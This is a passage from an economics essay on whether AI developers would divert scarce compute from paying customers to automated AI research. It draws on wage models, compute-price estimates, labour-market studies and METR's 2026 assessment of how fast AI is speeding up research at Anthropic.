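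Developers that turn customers away could also lose future business, because leads at the frontier are short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch AI's capability index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. A customer who leaves can therefore soon find a comparable model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

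If each unit sold also preserves future business worth k, the developer gains p + k from selling it, and research gets a/(p + k) units. With a = $60 million, p = $1 million and k = $250,000, research gets 48 units instead of 60.

However, competition also gives developers a reason to do more research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* observes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving, so it must keep improving them or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software. A developer that served its customers well but neglected research could also lose them.

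### Selling now to buy more compute later

The commercial argument applies even to a developer that cares only about research. Such a developer might still sell some of its compute, because the revenue could pay for more compute later.

Suppose a developer has already paid for 100 units of compute for this year and 100 for next year. It can sell the work of one unit for $1 million and rent an extra unit next year for $500,000. If it sells the work of 25 units this year, it earns $25 million, enough to rent 50 more units next year. It then has 75 units for research this year and 150 next year, or 225 in total, compared with 200 if it sold nothing. Patel's figures for Anthropic imply an even higher ratio of revenue to rent.

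Research has diminishing returns, so the total number of units is not quite the right measure. The table uses the earlier formula, in which research is worth a·ln(R) each year, with a = $60 million. The last column leaves out any money the developer could not spend on chips.

| Case | Research this year | Research next year | Value of research, compared with selling nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells nothing | 100 | 100 | – |
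| Sells 25 units and rents 50 more next year | 75 | 150 | +$7m |
| Rent rises by 30% | 75 | 138 | +$2m |
| Only 20 extra units are available | 75 | 120 | −$6m |
| The extra units arrive a year late | 75 | 100 | −$17m |

If chips arrive on time and at the expected price, selling is the better way to fund research. A 30% rise in rent, similar to the rise in chip prices in early 2026, removes most of the gain. Slow delivery turns it into a loss, because the developer has given up research this year and cannot make it up next year. Most data centres are booked so far ahead that a developer that decides to expand today may wait a long time for the chips. It could order early, counting on future revenue, but then it has to commit the money before it knows whether its customers will come.

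The shortage of compute that forces a developer to choose between research and customers also limits how much extra research its revenue can buy. Selling also delays research. In the example, each unit sold pays for two units next year, so selling makes sense only if research next year is worth more than half as much as research now. A developer might choose to do the research now if it expected rivals to overtake it within the year, or expected this year's research to speed up everything that followed.

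Reinvestment may only delay the point at which research crowds out ordinary work. In the example, the developer sells nothing in the second year because it has no later year to save for. The need to fund research gives a developer a reason to automate ordinary work while its compute is growing quickly, but not once it thinks its research is about to succeed.

### If one developer held back

If the leading developer stopped selling its best model, an insurance company that wanted to replace its claims clerks could turn to a rival's model or an open-weight one. The wait would depend on how far behind those models were.

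Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, published in May 2026, is that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

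A more recent check, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), used a different index and found similar results. It measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by looking up when a proprietary model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Some open models are already strong at office work. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

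These figures may understate the real lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show, although some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. A four-month lag could therefore be closer to eight. Even eight months may matter little to the insurance company if it needs a year or more to connect the system to its software and change how its staff work. The developer's restraint would delay the loss of clerks' jobs by some months at most.

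Withholding the strongest models would matter more for jobs that only those models can do. Raschka notes that companies may have reached open models' scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind what developers use internally than published figures show. If the leading companies stopped selling their best models, rivals could also no longer train on those models' outputs and might fall further behind. If all the leading developers did this at the same time, the insurance company would have only weaker models to choose from.

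Whoever runs an open-weight model still needs chips. When a bank downloads Kimi and runs it, Moonshot doesn't have to use its own compute, so Moonshot's opportunity cost no longer matters. But the bank has to rent chips in the same market as the frontier developers. In the earlier table, a developer with 200 units and a = $240 million valued one more unit for research at $1.2 million. If developers bid the rent up to that level, the bank would have to match it.

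The bank may be better placed to do so than a developer's customer was. In the earlier example, a unit of compute saved $4 million in wages, but the developer received only $1 million of that. A bank running an open model keeps the full $4 million, so it would still gain from renting at $1.2 million. Open-weight models can therefore automate work that a frontier developer would refuse to automate. If automating a task saved only $1 million in wages per unit of compute, people would keep doing it while the rent stayed that high.

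## Which ordinary jobs would be worth the compute

The tasks worth automating at that bank depend on the wages saved, the price of compute and the amount of compute each task needs. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) combines these factors in a model of an economy where AI can do every kind of work but compute is limited. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

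### Work that AI could do and people might keep

In the model, people and computers can both contribute to any task. The amount of a task ω that gets done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where L is human labour, Q is compute and α is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. If α is 10 for a task, 50 units of compute do five hours' worth of it. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for every task, so that enough compute could replace anyone. It could still be very large. A therapist's hour might take an enormous amount of compute to match, because the system would have to make up for the missing human touch. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy along with compute and assumes that computers can control the necessary machines.

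Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and accessory work. The economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing, and if the supply stayed fixed, the price would rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, logistics and science. The economy can keep growing with a fixed supply of accessory work, and the price stays moderate. His examples include hospitality, crafts, design and customer support. (He used the term accessory in his July 2025 draft and changed it to supplementary in the October version.) He warns that the boundary depends on what people want in the future.

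In this model, computers eventually automate all bottleneck work. Suppose computers grew more food every year while a fixed number of people delivered it. Food would pile up in warehouses, and each extra delivery would become more valuable, until a unit of compute raised output more in delivery than in farming. Compute would then move into delivery.

An extra hour of accessory work may never become that valuable. People keep a task if

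A·α(ω) > MPL,

where A is the value of a unit of compute in bottleneck work and MPL, the marginal product of labour, is the value of one more hour of the human work. If replacing a waiter for an hour takes 10 units of compute worth $3 each elsewhere, and the hour is worth $20, then automating it would waste $10.

Once AI does all the bottleneck work, a worker's wage depends on the compute that the worker saves:

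W(s) = A × CEU(s).

CEU(s), the compute-equivalent units of skill s, is the largest α among the tasks that someone with that skill can do. A nurse who can file records (1 unit an hour) or calm frightened patients (12 units an hour) would calm patients and, at $3 a unit, earn $36 an hour. People who do accessory work that AI has not taken over earn less than this formula gives, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work.

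Total output is then Y = A × (compute + the compute-equivalent of workers who compete with AI) + the output of the remaining workers. Output grows with compute, but wages level off, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo shows that total wages would still be higher than before AI, because a group of workers could always go on producing as they do now. He acknowledges that this proof fails if AI and people also compete for another scarce resource, such as land.

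By this formula, too, research that made compute more valuable would keep some ordinary jobs in human hands.

If compute is scarce, AI first takes over the tasks that need the least compute, and wages adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful and AI is limited only by what it can do, it takes over each task as soon as it is able to, and wages can drop suddenly.

Restrepo also works out how an economy should split its compute between science and production. In the long run, the best share for science is

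λ* = g / (βρ + (1 + β)γg),

where g is the growth rate of compute, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and γ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to growth. With g = 30%, ρ = 2% and γ = 1, science gets 48% of compute if β is 1 and 24% if β is 3. An economy that starts behind the scientific frontier should give science more than this at first and reduce the share later. This is the best split for society, not necessarily for one developer. Production keeps a large share in both cases, because scientific progress makes compute used in production more productive.

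### A job that pays $15 an hour

AI is cheaper than a person at a job if it uses fewer than w/r accelerator-hours for each hour of human work it replaces, where w is the hourly wage and r is the price of an accelerator-hour. If the job pays $15 an hour and an accelerator-hour costs $3, the limit is 5 accelerator-hours. If an accelerator-hour is worth $100 to the developer in research, the limit falls to 0.15 accelerator-hours, or nine minutes on one chip.

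Large customers now appear to pay less than $3 an hour to rent an accelerator. Dylan Patel estimated that a megawatt costs $10–15 million a year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025, 1.74 million H100-equivalents in 1.9 gigawatts, imply about 900 chips per megawatt, or 8 million accelerator-hours a year. Together, these figures give a price of $1.25–1.87 an hour, with a midpoint of about $1.60. Anthropic's deal with xAI gives an upper bound of $5.70 an hour, which assumes that the whole $15 billion a year paid for Colossus 1 alone.

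By the same conversion, $100 would make a megawatt of chips worth about $800 million a year, far more than anything seen so far.

| Price of an accelerator-hour | Basis for the price | Limit for a $15 job | Limit for a $60 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | Patel's usual cost of renting | 9.4 hours | 38 hours |
| $3 | Round figure | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| $6.20 | The most Anthropic has earned, at $50m a megawatt | 2.4 hours | 9.7 hours |
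| $12.50 | Dwarkesh Patel's hypothetical $100bn a gigawatt | 1.2 hours | 4.8 hours |
| $100 | Very valuable research | 0.15 hours | 0.6 hours |

The calculation leaves out the cost of checking the work. If a supervisor paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes checking each hour of AI work, that costs $5 and leaves $10 for compute. At $3 an accelerator-hour, the limit falls from 5 accelerators to 3.3. But employers pay taxes, benefits and recruitment costs on top of wages, which raises the limit.

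### How much compute an hour of work takes

The limits are of little use without an estimate of α, and the available estimates differ widely. One approach starts with the computing power of the human brain, which Restrepo puts at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. An H100 performs about 10^15, so matching a brain would take 10 to 1,000 of them. At $1.60 an hour for each H100, that is $16 to $1,600 per hour of work, so almost nobody would automate a job that pays $15 an hour.

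The other approach counts the tokens a language model needs to do the work. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this approach in a toy model of the market for cognitive work. The model sorts tasks into five tiers and assumes a number of tokens for each hour of human work. The table converts the tokens into accelerator-hours, assuming 10^18 operations per million tokens (the top of the post's range) and a chip running at full speed.

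| Tier of work | Tokens per hour of human work | Accelerator-hours | Cost at $1.60 | Cost at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100,000 | 0.03 | $0.04 | $3 |
| Standard | 1 million | 0.3 | $0.44 | $28 |
| Complex | 10 million | 2.8 | $4.40 | $280 |
| Expert | 100 million | 28 | $44 | $2,800 |
| Frontier | 10 billion | 2,800 | $4,400 | $280,000 |

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could replace at most about 170,000 people at ten chips each, but about 6 million people doing standard work at the token approach's 0.3 chips each. The token approach is closer to how companies use AI today, since a system that sorts insurance claims doesn't need to imitate everything a clerk's brain does. But the post's author says the token figures came mostly "out of thin air and intuition", and the model includes a scenario that raises them a thousandfold.

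With these figures, expensive compute protects some low-paid workers from automation more than others. At a compute price of $1.60, AI is cheaper than a $15-an-hour worker in the first three tiers. At $100, AI is too expensive for standard work but still does routine work for $3 an hour. The simplest jobs, which are often among the worst paid, are the hardest to protect because AI needs so little compute to do them.

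The post concludes that compute will limit the replacement of workers only if many extremely valuable tasks need enormous amounts of it. In one of its scenarios, employment in cognitive work is 28% below its baseline in 2030, and in another there are essentially no human workers left by 2034. Neither scenario uses up the available compute. The model covers only cognitive work and assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for a person in any task it can do.

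Automated AI research may be the kind of task the post describes. At 2,800 chips per worker, about 600 frontier workers would occupy OpenAI's entire stock of chips. The toy model is therefore consistent with the crowding-out argument, but it shows that the argument holds only if research can use huge amounts of compute and still cover the cost, even as the simplest work gets cheaper. The allocation model left open whether research is that valuable.

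Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Suppose a task needs 5 accelerator-hours for each hour of human work, so an AI system costs the same as a $15-an-hour worker when an accelerator-hour costs $3. If the compute needed falls 9-fold a year, it will reach 0.15 accelerator-hours in about 19 months, and automation will then break even at a shadow price of $100 per accelerator-hour. Research demand for compute could keep humans in the job only if the shadow price kept rising just as fast.

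Prices probably fall faster than the compute a task needs, because cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices. A customer who always buys the newest model may see no fall. The recent rise in chip rents is tiny compared with the 9-fold fall in the price of a fixed level of performance.

### Weak links

The break-even test treats each task separately, but most jobs combine tasks that depend on one another, an objection that Google DeepMind researcher Seb Krier made to the toy model. If AI can do most but not all of a job, the remaining tasks become more valuable, and the worker is harder to replace than the task-by-task calculation suggests.

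Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a growth model around this idea. Firms switch a task from labour to machines when

ψk/r ≥ ψl/w,

where ψk and ψl are the output of a unit of capital and a unit of labour on that task, r is the price of capital and w is the wage. This is the same break-even test as before, with α = ψl/ψk. The difference is that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so the slowest tasks hold back output as a whole. If the elasticity is one half and machines can do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts, output can rise only tenfold while people do the same amount of the remaining 10%.

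At the moment a firm switches, the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch makes the firm no more productive. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster. They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, almost all the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

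Their simulation starts from these historical rates. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Whether the last few tasks are ever automated makes little difference to output over those 75 years.

Jones and Tonetti call their paper very preliminary and say its weakest link is that they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks had been automated. The paper also bases its pace on the past, with machines gaining 5 percentage points a year on workers. That rate is a poor guide to AI systems if the cost of a given performance falls 9-fold or more. But the tasks that haven't been automated would limit the effect of even very cheap AI.

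AI as Normal Technology estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did all of it instantly, the engineer would still have to do the other two thirds, and so could finish at most 1.5 times as much. Deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result may take longer when there is more code. The keynote also reports that leading agents became much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability, including whether they give the same result each time, improved by only five or ten percentage points. A company that has to check every answer saves less than it would expect from the price of tokens.

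Under both the weak-links argument and the crowding-out argument, people keep some jobs for longer, but for different reasons. In the weak-links argument, the remaining tasks hold back output, so wages for them rise, and so does the amount of compute worth using on them. In the crowding-out argument, the price of compute rises, so less of it is worth using on each task. An observer would have to look at wages and chip prices as well as jobs to tell which was happening.

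### What people use AI for now

Anthropic's Economic Index is the most detailed public record of the kinds of work people give to an AI system. It samples conversations with Claude, matches each one to a task in a US government database of occupations, and uses the pay in those occupations to estimate what the work is worth. It covers only Anthropic's customers, who are not typical of the workforce.

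The first edition, which Anthropic published in 2025, found the most use in mid-to-high-wage occupations such as programming and data science, and less in the lowest- and highest-paid ones. In February 2026, the average task on Claude.ai belonged to an occupation paying $47.90 an hour, down from $49.30 three months earlier, according to Anthropic (2026). The average American wage was $37.30, according to PPC Land. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations. People had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations, but Claude didn't necessarily do a quarter of the work in them.

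People use Claude mostly for better-paid work, although the balance is shifting. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report that newer users bring lower-wage tasks. Much of the fall in the average wage associated with Claude tasks between November and February came from simple questions about sport or the weather, so it is weak evidence about low-paid jobs. Customer service, a clearer example of lower-paid work, is common among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, where AI is more likely to handle a task without a person involved. Transport, food preparation and construction make up a much smaller share of Claude use than of employment.

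The June report also shows that a typical conversation about work in the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the lowest-paid third. Marketing managers earn $80 an hour, 2.2 times the $37 that editors earn, but conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks. On that comparison, low-paid work earns slightly more per token than high-paid work, so developers would have no special reason to cut its compute first.

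But pharmacists, for example, earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks use a twentieth of the tokens. The figures also don't measure α directly, because they count tokens per conversation rather than per hour of work. And users choose Opus, a more expensive class of model, more often for better-paid tasks. For each extra $10 of hourly wage, Opus's share of conversations rises by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points among businesses and developers who connect to Claude directly. Counting tokens alone therefore understates the compute that better-paid work receives.

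### Pay and hiring

Studies of the labour market disagree about whether AI has reduced pay or jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Anthropic's data to identify the most exposed of 321 occupations and compared them with the rest from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the exposed occupations was 6.7% lower, with no detectable effect on employment. The reduction in growth was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while the highest-paid showed no significant change. Edlich and Slok, who work for Apollo, interpret this as firms keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. But low wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so part of the slowdown may have happened without AI.

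*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25. After late 2022, their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. Employment changed more than pay did. Critics have pointed to higher interest rates and to overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the gap remains when they compare workers within the same firm and when they leave out technology firms. This makes those explanations less likely, but it can't show that AI caused the gap.

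In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude also reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Customers willing to talk to their supplier may have had better experiences than most, and layoff counts don't include people who were never hired.

Anthropic's own workforce is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Junior technical posts made up a smaller share of its hiring. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so human attention had become the limit on what the agents could do. Anthropic can use its own models without paying a customer's price, but it still couldn't turn more compute directly into more finished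 work.

Some occupations exposed to AI have not shrunk. AI as Normal Technology points out that machine translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Employment of radiologists has grown, partly because faster and cheaper scans increase demand for them. In both cases, AI was cheap enough to do much of the work long before a shortage of compute could have explained why the jobs remained.

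## Whether compute spent on automated research pays back

Research can displace ordinary work only if a chip earns more in research than serving customers. No developer has published what a chip earns in research. The available measurements cover how much AI speeds up research, and most come from companies with an interest in the results. Estimating the return on compute from these speedups requires a model of how research uses chips.

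### How compute limits the gain

In one simple model, progress in AI software depends on two inputs:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) credits the model to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Labour means the human and AI researchers who come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and compute means the chips that run the tests, so each input limits how useful the other is. Progress speeds up about 3.5 times if labour grows tenfold with compute fixed, and about 1.4 times if compute doubles with labour fixed. Doubling both doubles the speed of progress. The model places labour and compute midway between strong substitutes and strong complements, the two results of the earlier empirical estimate, and nobody has enough data to estimate the exponents precisely.

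The formula also gives the slowdown from moving chips from experiments to AI researchers. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute to run experiments for its human staff, then gives 10 of those units to AI researchers. Cutting experiments to 50 units would by itself slow progress by 8%, since (50/60)^0.45 = 0.92. To make up for this, the AI researchers have to add at least 16% to the labour of the human staff. If they triple the total labour, progress is 1.7 times as fast as before.

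Returns to research compute diminish more slowly as AI takes over more of the labour. While people do most of the work, extra chips mainly run experiments, and progress grows with compute to the power of 0.45. In the earlier example of a developer with 200 units, research would then have to become 1.9 times as valuable before the developer gave it all of them. Once AI does all the labour, extra chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. The best split of research chips is 55% for the researchers and 45% for the experiments, and doubling the total doubles progress. Because returns no longer diminish, the developer would put every chip into research as soon as research was worth more than sales. Real returns would probably still diminish somewhat, because thousands of copies of the AI would duplicate some of one another's work.

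### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used Claude models to make the ratings, so Claude was judging its own share of the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Six months of growth is weak evidence for such a forecast.

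The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up that work. Even if the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the staff could finish at most 1.35 times as much. In September, Anthropic reported that it had not found a sustained twofold speed-up. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model.

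OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The time people spend intervening must be subtracted from the labour the agents add. OpenAI's next goal, with a target date of March 2028, is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

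Staff estimate much larger gains. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived, and that 130 employees surveyed in March estimated that the model Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by a median of four. Anthropic said the code figure overstated the gain in output, which it thought was a little below fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain as AI being as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, including meetings and thinking, and calls that very unlikely.

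Even a real fourfold gain in labour would speed up progress only about 2.1 times if compute stayed fixed. In a July note, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, guessed that the overall pace of progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, which matches the formula. METR also suggested that some of the extra code might add nothing to the research, for instance because employees enjoy producing it.

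METR (2026) reported in February that AI had made experienced open-source developers 19% slower in an early-2025 experiment. In a later round, developers from the original group finished tasks 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because some developers and tasks that stood to gain most never entered the experiment. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR therefore had reason to distrust company surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey offered little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic had framed them poorly.

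### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Much of the public case that automated research pays back rests on benchmark scores. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised the team. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year,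 according to thezvi.

Lorica writes that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees said that most of the help came from AI assisting people, and that AI made few contributions on its own.

Employees' estimates of their own gains imply a faster speed-up than the benchmarks show. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the estimate staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The table applies the formula to these figures, assuming compute for experiments grows at its usual rate.

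| Estimate | Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's guess at the gain needed to double progress | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Anthropic survey, Mythos Preview | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| Staff estimates, Mythos 5 | about 6 times | 2.7 times |
| Staff estimates, best internal model | 12 times | 3.9 times |
| METR's benchmark result, worked backwards | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |

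If the formula is roughly right, the latest staff estimates are nearly four times too high. Those estimates came partly from informal polls. The newest model had also been in use for only part of the year, so some of the gap could close as its effects reach later models.

The benchmark result depends a good deal on the method. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. The choice of tasks may matter too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd looked at an earlier difference between Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while mathematics drives more of Epoch AI's. Coding tasks are more useful for judging automated research than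 for predicting what the models would earn in ordinary work. METR also warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are hard to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

A new method can speed up AI progress even if AI isn't doing the research. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures since 2023 and linked it to reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models existed before October 2025, so they alone cannot explain a change then, but another advance of that kind could.

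Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

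NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens. Anthropic could have benefited from either result. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster research, but its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. A high figure would also bring the company closer to a threshold in its safety policy.

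### Who paid for the speed-up

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting that threshold. Progress must run twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

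METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also give its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to expand this compute in proportion. If researchers become K times as productive and get K times the compute, the formula gives K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times the progress. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% this way attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra compute.

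The same 1.9-fold speed-up therefore has two possible explanations. Anthropic's researchers could be 3.2 times as productive, with compute for experiments growing as usual, or they could be 1.9 times as productive and have 1.9 times the usual compute. In the first case, each chip running experiments yields 1.9 times as much progress as usual. In the second, the yield per chip has not changed, because the company kept adding chips until the last one was worth no more than before. A steady return on research compute is consistent with the crowding-out argument, which predicts that better AI draws chips into research.

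Tadepalli's proportional expansion makes sense if every extra chip costs the same, as in the fixed-price allocation model. If extra chips cost more, the company would buy fewer and AI would account for more of the combined gain. For AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.4 times with each doubling of compute for experiments. Chip rents rose far less in early 2026, by 30%. But rents may understate the cost, because a company that cannot get chips in time has to take them from customers or from training, which may cost it much more.

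Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had made them worth running, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. Customers still have reason to care whether the speed-up needed extra chips, because those chips could have served them. Anthropic has not published how much compute it uses for experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how large the expansion was.

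### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

A lead in AI compounds only if faster research produces systems that speed up the next round by at least as much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that happens. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. It requires that

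return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

Each term is an elasticity. Efficiency means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the compute. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect vary widely, so it is uncertain whether the condition holds. In one, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and in another by a factor of ten. If research effort triples every year, these imply returns of about 1.1 and 2.1. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency would have to raise research effort by about 84% in the first case and 39% in the second.

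Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that AI progress can sustain itself through automated research only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they roughly estimate that productivity has risen about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would rise about 2.4 times at that rate, but it would have to quadruple. The feedback loop therefore falls short of sustaining itself, though they think it is getting stronger. Engineers tend to overestimate their gains, so 9% may be too high. But Anthropic's newest internal models, which METR reported on after the estimate was made, may have raised the figure since. The paper is not fully independent of METR's other work, because METR employs its lead author and helped to fund it.

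The more dramatic forecasts assume that compute spent on automated research pays back. Cotra's claim that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds. METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which supports her, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in.

Automating AI research can still be valuable without runaway feedback. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much it would speed up progress in that case, as long as compute keeps growing. Part of the speed-up would come from the number and quality of automated researchers, which can grow much faster than those of a human workforce.

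Speed-ups can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose efficiency depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the compute, eliminating the compute used by one would only double overall efficiency. Progress would then stall until AI could also improve the other process. They expect larger gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making inference faster, than where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures. A developer that moved its chips into research during such a speed-up might see its returns fall soon afterwards.

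They also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. A system could become much better at research on algorithms without becoming much better at office work, which would affect both terms of the allocation model. If the value of research rose by a factor of 1.9, in step with its speed, a would go from $60 million to $114 million. The developer would want 114 units of compute for research but has only 100, so it would sell nothing. Without broad improvement, the price of ordinary work would stay low, which favours research. But research pays off largely through later sales, so a narrow improvement would also raise a by less. Benchmark scores on well-specified tasks cannot show which effect is larger.

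Sales can also add to the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues include the extra income that better AI produces, which pays for more chips and data, and note that the same reasoning applies to a single firm's revenue. With this income included, AI progress could sustain its own acceleration even if research alone could not. A developer that stopped selling would lose that part of the acceleration unless investors replaced the money.

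## What company accounts and compute estimates show

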